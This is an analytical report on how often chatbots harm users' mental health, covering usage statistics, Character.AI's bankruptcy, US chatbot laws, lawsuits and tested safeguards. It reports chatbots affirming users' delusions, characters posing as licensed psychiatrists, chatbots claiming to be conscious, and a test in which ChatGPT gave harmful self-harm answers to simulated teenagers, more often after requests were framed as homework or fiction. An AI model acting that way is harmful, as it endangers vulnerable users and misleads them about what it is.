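If OpenAI's 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the system catches 90% of true cases with no false alarms, the true share is 0.17%, or 1.3 million people. If the system also wrongly flags one in 1,000 users who don't have the problem, the true share falls to 0.06%, or about 445,000 people. This difference of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by a factor of three, though it would hardly matter when measuring something common.

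False flags inflate a count of users more than a count of messages, because each user sends many messages and any of them could be flagged by mistake. In July 2025 the average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, and its errors were spread randomly across messages, it would flag about 0.26% of users every week even if nobody were in crisis. OpenAI presumably guards against this, perhaps by reading whole conversations or requiring several signs before it counts a user, but it would be useful to know how.

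### Companionship in Claude conversations

In 2025, Anthropic measured how often people use its assistant, Claude, for emotional purposes. It called a conversation "affective" if the user was seeking interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or sexual or romantic roleplay. Of 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations, 2.9% were affective, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

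That is fewer than about 22,300 conversations in the sample, and the figure measures use, which might be entirely harmless. It also probably understates how much of people's time with Claude is personal, because it counts conversations. A programmer who opens 30 new conversations in a week would count 30 times, while a lonely person who returns to the same one every night would count once, even if they spent the same number of hours with Claude.

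The sample came from Anthropic's own Free and Pro services, so it excludes apps that other businesses have built on Claude, including any companion apps. Anthropic also says that Claude is not designed for emotional support, so people who want a romantic partner are likely to look elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that companionship is a small part of how people use Claude's own website, but it is weak evidence about any other chatbot.

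Another Anthropic count was higher because it used a broader definition. About 6% of a million Claude conversations were requests for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The most common topics were health and wellness (27%) and career development (26%). The article says "tens of thousands of people" asked for such advice, which is right only if most of those conversations came from different people.

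### Crises on companion apps

Figures from general assistants may greatly understate how common these problems are on apps that people choose because they want someone to confide in. An earlier study, *Chatbots and Mental Health* by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, examined real conversations on two companion apps and found mental-health crises in "a nonnegligible minority" of them. In a separate test, companion apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly.

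This is rare independent evidence from actual use, but it comes from only two apps. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because it measures a share of conversations and OpenAI's figure is a share of people over a week. Users in crisis probably talk more than others, so they would account for a larger share of conversations than of users. For example, if 1% of an app's users are in crisis and have ten conversations a week while everyone else has two, almost 5% of conversations could involve a crisis.

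### What Character.AI's account numbers can show

Character.AI's account numbers are public, but there is no public estimate of how many of its users were in crisis. The company's records showed that more than 21.6 million American accounts had been created by 13 March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these numbers come from a court notice filed by a group of states, which took them from Kentucky's complaint.

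The total includes every account opened by that date. Some people have several accounts, and some tried the service only once, in 2023, so the total is not comparable with the 20 million people worldwide who reportedly used Character.AI each month.

Just under 10% of the accounts belonged to users who declared an age under 18 when they signed up, but the real share of children was probably higher. Some of those users have since become adults, but the states argue that Character.AI had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. If one in ten of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to a child who gave a false birthdate, the number of children's accounts would nearly double.

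Figures for how much people used the service are no more reliable. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a press report that users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month with Character.AI's chatbots, or about 100 minutes a month for each of its 20 million monthly users. The Public Citizen report quoted earlier gives average use of 93 minutes *a day*. Both could be true if the daily average covers only people who opened the app that day, but then only about 720,000 people would have used it on a typical day. That seems low for a service of this size, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong or measures something else. An estimate of harm per hour of use would be nearly 30 times higher if it used the 100-minute monthly average instead of the 93-minute daily one.

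Character.AI could probably have published much better numbers. Kentucky alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including children under 13. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says that the records put up for sale in the company's bankruptcy included risk scores for users it had flagged. If so, the company could have counted those users. The scores might be badly wrong for individuals, for the reasons in the classifier example, and nobody outside the company can check how it calculated them.

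The chance to find out how common these problems are may be disappearing. When Character.AI announced the result of the auction in December 2026, it said that the accounts and data of under-18s would not pass to the buyer. That is good for the children's privacy, but without that data the new owner probably could not count past crises among them.

### How many replies are dangerous?

OpenAI also estimated in its post that an update had cut the rate of ChatGPT replies falling short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean, for example, a fall from 30% of replies to about 10%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

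The post does give absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users get a bad reply each week, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A reply can also fall short of the standard without being dangerous, for example by leaving out a helpline number. Even clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

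Outside researchers' tests have the same limitation. In the study described by Scienceline (2026), researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, most of them meant for mental-health care, and graded each chatbot as adequate, marginal or inadequate. The result is the share of chatbots that received each grade, so a failing app with 500 users counts as much as one with 50 million.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), another study of Claude, which Anthropic helped to produce, comes closest to giving a rate from real use. It used a language model to assess 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. The study could not follow users afterwards, so it did not measure how often such distortion occurred.

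### Injuries, and the deaths that would happen anyway

Nobody knows how many injuries chatbots cause. Counting the users who came to harm wouldn't answer this, because with so many users, many would come to harm anyway. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT contributed to none of the deaths. Altman made nearly the same calculation in a September 2025 interview and got 1,500 a week.

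Many of those people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died, simply because they used it every week. A death soon after a conversation is therefore weak evidence unless the messages themselves connect the two. The number is no reassurance about the chatbot's safety either, because if the chatbot caused another 50 deaths a week and prevented 30, neither change would be visible in a total of about 1,400 that nobody is counting.

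### From complaints to a rate

Complaints seem to offer a way around these problems, because they start with somebody who believes that harm occurred. If *R* is the number of complaints, *v* is the share that are genuine and not duplicates, and *r* is the share of harmed users who complain, then

number harmed = R × v / r

Dividing by the number of users gives a rate. The estimate depends heavily on *r*. For example, a hypothetical app with a million users receives 200 genuine complaints of serious harm in one year.

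| Share of harmed users who complain | Number harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 in 5 |

Two hundred complaints could come from a fairly safe product or a disastrous one, depending on what share of harmed users complain. An app maker that describes 200 complaints from a million users as "a rate of 0.02%" is assuming that everyone it harmed complained. A campaigner who calls them "the tip of the iceberg" is assuming that few did, usually without any more evidence. For the same reason, the 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project can't be scaled up into an estimate for the whole population.

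The share who complain must also vary a great deal with the type of harm. An adult who receives an unwanted sexual message knows it at once and can quickly post a review. By contrast, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. While she was alive, nobody else knew enough to complain. Harmful replies to suicidal users could therefore be more common than unwanted sexual messages, even if ten times as many people complain about the messages.

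The simplest way to estimate *r* is to ask a random sample of users whether a chatbot has harmed them and whether they told the company. The survey of American children described earlier came close, but it covered whether they had told a trusted adult, not whether anyone had then contacted the company.

Another method, capture–recapture, was developed for counting wild animals. Suppose 200 harmed users complained to the company, 50 complained to a regulator, and 10 did both. A fifth of the people who complained to the regulator also complained to the company. If the regulator's list is a fair sample of everyone harmed, then about a fifth of all harmed users complained to the company, and the total number harmed is around 1,000.

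The method requires matching two lists by name, which the public copies of FTC complaints don't allow. It also assumes that people who complain in one place are no more likely to complain in the other. But people angry enough to write to a regulator have often written to the company first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out people who could never appear on either list because they have died or still believe what the chatbot told them.

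### What has been counted so far

| Quantity | Who has measured something close to it | What nobody appears to have published |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | OpenAI: weekly shares of ChatGPT users showing signs of a crisis, October 2025 | The error rates behind those shares, a yearly figure, or any equivalent for Character.AI or Replika |
| Conversations showing a crisis | De Freitas and colleagues: two companion apps | A current figure for any major companion or roleplay service |
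| Companionship and roleplay | Anthropic: under 0.5% of conversations on Claude's own service | The share in apps that other businesses build on Claude |
| Children using the service | Character.AI's records, as cited by the states: over 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 | How many children were really using it, and how many were in crisis |
| Dangerous replies | OpenAI and outside researchers: failure rates in tests chosen to be difficult | The share of real replies to people in crisis that are dangerous |
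| Complaints | Regulators, support groups and researchers: partial counts from separate sources | Companies' own totals, and the share of harmed users who complain |
| Resulting injuries | Nobody | Any rate, for any chatbot |

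## What must companies record and disclose, and when are they liable?

Many of the missing figures, such as how often a chatbot raises the subject of suicide, could come only from companies' own records. Lawmakers can require companies to publish these figures, which can also emerge as evidence in lawsuits. So far the laws require little such disclosure, and the best-known lawsuit ended before trial.

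| Law or bill | Status | What a company must count or keep | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 | The number of crisis referrals, and a description of its protocols | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online |
| New York, AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Nothing | Nobody |
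| California, Adam's Law | Main duties start in July 2027 | Some children's conversations about self-harm, for at least three years | Nobody automatically |
| Virginia, HB 635 | Not passed | A catalogue of incidents, and quarterly figures | The public |
| Virginia, SB 796 | Not passed | Known deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies linked to the chatbot | The state attorney general, within 15 days |

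### Crisis protocols in California and New York

SB 243 covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Coverage therefore depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how the company advertises it. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or a business's own work, video-game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice assistants. JCOTS cites analyses warning that these exemptions might cover mainstream chatbots. That seems unlikely for ChatGPT, because people don't use it only for work. Eichen and Leong also expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, in an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

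The duties apply to the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to Californians. An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must publish the protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A company that only supplies the underlying model does not seem to count as an operator, and the law does not require the operator to tell that company about a dangerous reply.

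From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. This number could easily mislead people. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 users who mention suicide in a year. One detects 9,000 of them, the other detects 500, and both apps show each detected user one referral. The safer app will report 9,000 referrals and the more dangerous one 500. A company could also report a high number because its classifier flags song lyrics, or because the same few users saw the notice every night.

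A user total would help a little, but the law allows the report to include *only* the referral count and the protocols. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also would have required regular independent audits. The final law dropped both counts and the audits, but operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". That wording may be left over from the draft, since operators no longer have to report the result.

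New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, a narrower test than California's. An operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and must refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). It must also tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (but no more than once a day) and every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

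Only the state can enforce the New York law, so users cannot sue under it (Mondaq, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day (Carpenter Wellington, *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*). In California, someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They should be able to prove fairly easily that a company had no protocol, but it will be harder to prove that this caused their injury.

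### What Adam's Law adds for children

California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

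Operators must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Asking users to type in a birthdate will probably not be enough, because the state's proposed age-check rules reject that method, according to Eichen and Leong. By default, children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot will keep no memory between conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

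The law also requires an operator that admits children to give other people, such as parents and teachers, a public way to report a danger to a child. The attorney general must open a separate complaint system by January 2028. However, the law doesn't require the operator to answer reports, count them or publish anything about them, so the father who found Coach Max on his daughter's phone could file a report but might hear nothing back.

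Children and parents can sue over actual harm from violations of most of the safety rules, but only public prosecutors can enforce the rules on the reporting system. The penalties for breaking those rules are, per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

The rules on evidence are stronger. Once an operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records in an exportable form for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. The law doesn't give parents a new right to read these records, so they would still have to rely on existing privacy law or a lawsuit.

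Under the legislation, an operator faced with a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher describes a stricter rule, writing that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

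Read literally, the new law also seems to leave children without special protections for six months. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexual content, but the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. The general crisis protocol still applies during the gap.

Independent audits start later still, by January 2029, and until 2032 they apply only to operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Companion apps typically earn far less, so the audits will cover OpenAI and Google but probably not the small companion apps that have done worst in tests.

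### Other states, Congress and other countries

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS, and several had modeled theirs on SB 243. Many of these laws focus on children, partly because a White House order that discourages state regulation of AI makes an exception for child safety.

Virginia's SB 796 would have come closest to medicine's reporting system for drugs, because it would have required companies to report individual deaths and injuries. It covered only incidents a company knew about, so a company that never looked for them would have had little to report. The legislature sent both Virginia bills to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study, and JCOTS recommended trying again, with reports on adverse incidents and a yearly report on users' complaints.

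Congress had passed no chatbot law as of August 2026, though the House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require crisis resources for children and a break reminder after three hours. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. The SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, but it would stop states from passing laws on the same matters, so it could replace parts of Adam's Law with weaker rules.

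The European Union puts more of the duty on model makers. Under its AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An EU directive on product liability applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and counts software as a product, so a European family should not have to argue over whether a chatbot is one.

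In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers services where users share characters with each other, but a chatbot that talks with only one person at a time could fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator ordered Character.AI and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children from sexual and self-harm content, with daily fines for refusing to answer.

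### What the FTC and the attorneys general asked for

The FTC made a similar demand in September 2025, when it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked what they had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions, limit harm to children, and warn users and parents. It also asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own rules.

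The FTC can compel answers to such questions without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but the answers help outsiders only if the agency publishes what it learns. JCOTS's review of investigations, written almost a year later, mentions the orders but no findings, and the FTC does not seem to have published any since.

The states' demands were more specific. In a letter dated 9 December, a group of attorneys general (2025) told the makers of most major chatbots to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. Several concerned the handling of complaints:

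- log incidents publicly, along with the corrections made
- set a public timetable for responses, for example 24 hours for high-risk replies
- sort complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics
- tell users if a chatbot has exposed them to potentially harmful replies
- offer clear complaint channels, including anonymous ones, and test that they work

A 24-hour limit for answering high-risk complaints would have helped Allan Brooks only if someone at OpenAI had recognised his as high-risk, so a company would need to publish how it grades complaints as well as how quickly it answers them.

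The proposal to notify users would be harder to carry out. The letter defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, including replies in which the chatbot seems human. That definition covers both a wrong train time and a companion's "I missed you", although companies would have to notify users only about potentially harmful replies. Companies would need a much narrower definition to avoid sending so many warnings that people ignore them.

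The letter itself has no legal force. The attorneys general warned that companies might already be violating state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and unlicensed mental-health advice. They also said that many of their offices had received similar complaints, but gave no number.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death go ahead. Character.AI and Google, both defendants, had asked her to dismiss the case. Two parts of her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, matter for other cases.

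The first concerns product liability, the area of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Courts have usually applied it to physical objects and not to the ideas in a book or film. Conway held that Character.AI's app was a product for Garcia's claims about its defects, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

The distinction between design and words is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design issue, while the last message Sewell Setzer received is words. But the company chose a model and a character system that made such words likely. If a court counts that choice as design, product liability could cover most of the harms that families describe. If it counts only the words, a family could sue over the missing age check but perhaps not over what the chatbot wrote.

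On free speech, the companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as it protects films and video games. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. But she accepted that Character.AI could raise its users' right to receive speech. That could become the stronger argument, because an adult who wants a dark story has an interest in reading it whether or not a person wrote it.

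Conway also allowed claims against Google to continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. That theory could matter to any company whose model runs inside somebody else's app.

The ruling came before either side had to prove anything, and it does not bind other courts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with several other families' suits, without disclosing the terms. So no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, no appeals court reviewed the distinction between design and expression, and the public did not get the evidence a trial would have produced.

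### Cases that don't depend on a death

State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what a company told its customers. Kentucky's lawsuit accuses Character.AI of presenting the service as safe for minors and leaving out known dangers. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Lawyers who advise companies on such cases wrote the article, and they expect other states to copy the approach.

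To win on those claims, Kentucky would mainly need to show that the company misled people, and it might not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular suicide. If staff had read complaints about dangerous replies before the company advertised the app as safe, those complaints would be evidence of what the company knew.

Florida took a similar approach against OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of leading consumers to believe that ChatGPT had clinical expertise. In an even narrower case, Pennsylvania's medical board took action against Character.AI in May 2026 over "Emilie", a character that called itself a "Doctor of Psychiatry", JCOTS reports. The board's complaint is about practising medicine without a licence, so it doesn't have to show that a patient was injured. The parties will probably dispute whether a fictional character can practise medicine at all, especially if an on-screen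 notice says that it isn't real.

### The newer suits, and how companies defend themselves

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The law firms expect the cases to join a group of suits in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which mostly concern the design and release of GPT-4o.

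Google also faces claims over Gemini. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports one from a North Carolina couple, who allege that the version on school-issued Chromebooks led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. The case has moved to a federal court in California. It raises an unusual question about responsibility, because the school presumably chose the product and the parents may have had no say.

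Companies' main defences include free speech, which the Garcia ruling left open, and causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. In its reply to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

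The Habib family's lawyers seem to have prepared for this argument. They describe Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but teenagers often hide distress, so the investigation could have missed another one. The full conversation will probably be the most important evidence.

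The other defence is misuse. OpenAI argued that Adam had violated its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. Disguising a request as fiction does make the company's task harder. But manufacturers generally have to guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee, and a company can easily foresee that teenagers will use a free chatbot without asking their parents.

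As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death, self-harm or delusions. The nearest comparisons are from social media. JCOTS describes a $375 million verdict for New Mexico against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case that found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. These cases suggest that courts will accept arguments about design and deception, but they don't establish how a court would treat a product that writes the harmful words itself.

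### What happens to Character.AI's promises, debts and chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits. Bot Mutiny reports that the states that had investigated the company had been negotiating safety terms with it but "could not reach agreement" before it filed. The states' later demands included proper age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale.

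Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract for the sale of Character.ai left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data. The court could still add them to the order approving a sale. Otherwise, a new owner would take over the app without being bound by all of the previous owner's promises.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models. Disney, whose characters the service had earlier removed after a legal demand, bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims. These figures come from the company's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which says the buyer is committed to keeping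 high safety and privacy standards. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and they were expected to be completed around the end of the month.

The new owner must follow the law even where it isn't bound by earlier promises. Whoever runs the app will need a crisis protocol in California and New York. If the new owner lets minors back into open-ended chats, Adam's Law will apply from July 2027. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could then cost up to $50 million, which is more than the cash and other consideration the company has announced for the platform.

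People with claims against the old company are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits, although states can usually continue to enforce their laws. Courts often allow a buyer to take a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims. A family that had not yet sued might then have to seek payment from the sale money, alongside other creditors, rather than from the business that now runs the chatbot.

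User chats have caused the biggest dispute. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer them (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The attorneys general say it promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The disagreement may depend on whether handing over data along with a whole business counts as selling it. The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories.

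At the end of October the judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court, but did not require one. The court later ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have also opposed the sale of the data.

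The company's decision to exclude under-18s' accounts from the sale meets only part of the objection, because the buyer would still get the chats of any children the company had recorded as adults. Excluding a chat also does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them and whether the company had the right to use the data.

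Deleting the children's chats would protect their privacy but could also destroy the best evidence of what happened to them. Adam's Law will start requiring companies to keep such records in July 2027, six months after the sale is due to close. Courts can order a company to preserve evidence for existing lawsuits, but a parent who has not yet discovered the conversations cannot ask for such an order. In its announcement, the company doesn't say who will keep the children's data or for how long.

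## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost users?

The new laws require several safeguards, but there is little evidence yet that these safeguards protect anyone. For example, a helpline message works only if the app recognises that the user is in crisis and shows the message, the user contacts the helpline, and the person who answers can help. Most of the evidence is about how the app responds, because researchers can test that in an afternoon by posing as a user.

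The steps after detection may matter more than detection itself. Suppose that 1,000 users are in crisis, the app shows a helpline number to 700 of them, and 5% of those call, which makes 35 calls. Better detection that reached 950 users would add 12 or 13 calls, while a better message that doubled the share who call would add 35. A company that counts only the messages it shows could easily spend its effort on detection instead of improving the message.

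### Age limits, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November. Until that date it would limit them to two hours a day at first and less later (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban covered about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This reason was unusual for a chatbot company because it implies that better filters would not be enough.

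Teenagers could still create images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. They could also use "Stories", a guided form of interactive fiction.

The weakest part of the ban was working out who was under 18. At first, the company estimated users' ages from the types of character they chose. While the company was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users only had to enter a date of birth and could easily give a false one. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, also describes the service's age enforcement as weak, but the evidence that children still get in is anecdotal.

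The ban also affected some adults. In mid-November, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that adults were getting warnings that they would lose their chats, but the app gave them no way to prove their age. The site suggested they could check whether the company had really flagged them by using the app for two hours straight.

Any system that estimates age will miss some children and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose a service has 2 million children and 18 million adults, and its software catches 80% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will miss 400,000 children and flag 900,000 adults, who will make up more than a third of everyone flagged. Those adults may then have to send identity documents to a company that already holds their private conversations.

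Nobody appears to have published a count of the children Character.AI's checks caught, or a study of how those children fared. Some may have gone back to their friends and others moved to an app with weaker rules. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who depended on its characters.

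OpenAI also estimates users' ages from clues such as when an account is active and what topics are discussed. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute opened accounts as adults and used them for many days. ChatGPT never switched those accounts to its teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Even perfect age checks would not protect vulnerable adults. Only about 13 of the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project concerned someone under 18. Those accounts are not a representative sample, but they describe many serious harms that an age limit could not have prevented.

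### Crisis messages

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested whether ChatGPT referred teenagers in crisis to help. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the chatbot missed more than one in four of the referrals the testers thought it should have made.

A crisis message can also appear beside a dangerous answer. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a campaign group, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from each of four accounts for simulated 13-year-olds. According to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, which gives the fullest account of the method, CCDH judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and some of those included crisis resources. When researchers persisted, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, the total rose to 98. The questions were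 deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful answers. The test does show that a company could report a referral for a conversation that made the user less safe.

Repeatedly telling a user to seek help may not work either. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but he still died by suicide.

A helpline number is a minor interruption for most users, but it is worse for someone who has just confided in the chatbot for the first time and gets a standard notice instead of a reply.

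### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A plain reminder that a chatbot is software has almost no downside and might make some users who are misled or unsure stop and think. Some characters claim to be licensed therapists, some chatbots claim to be conscious, and children may be unsure what to believe. In nearly half of the Human Line Project accounts with clear delusions, the user thought the AI was conscious.

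Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding other users that a chatbot isn't human could be useless or even dangerous. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human, and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school. Confiding strengthens the attachment, so a reminder could increase the dependence that lawmakers want to reduce.

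They also worry that reminders could cause distress. A lonely person may take comfort from a chatbot and still be sad that it is only a chatbot. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A reminder during that conversation would tell her something she already knows and finds painful.

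Their most serious warning is that a reminder might lead someone to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. The evidence for this is thin, and neither of the following examples involves a reminder. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo also mentioned two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks before they died, a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities. She said it was unclear whether that interest had led to the chatbot use or both came from other troubles.

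There is better evidence that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Many of the writers knew that their companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. Reminders that a chatbot is software could be pointless for people like them but useful for people who have come to believe that it is conscious. There seems to be no trial that compares people who receive reminders with people who don't.

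Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want to keep reminders, but they want researchers to work out when to send them and when to hold them back, for example during an emotional conversation. New York's law instead requires reminders every three hours. If average use of Character.AI is 93 minutes a day, most users would rarely see them.

### Breaks and time limits

A time limit restricts use more than a break prompt, which only suggests that the user stop. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. He could have dismissed a break prompt with one tap, but a two-hour daily limit would have prevented most of that use unless he opened another account.

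Time limits probably do less to prevent attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to a chatbot that they used for only 5 to 10 minutes each weekday. A pause also leaves the conversation history in place. OpenAI's 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. If a chatbot has agreed with a delusion for weeks and keeps those messages, a night's rest may help the user but won't change what the model reads. California's default for children addresses this more directly by stopping the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations, but the chatbot would also forget that a child had mentioned suicide the day before.

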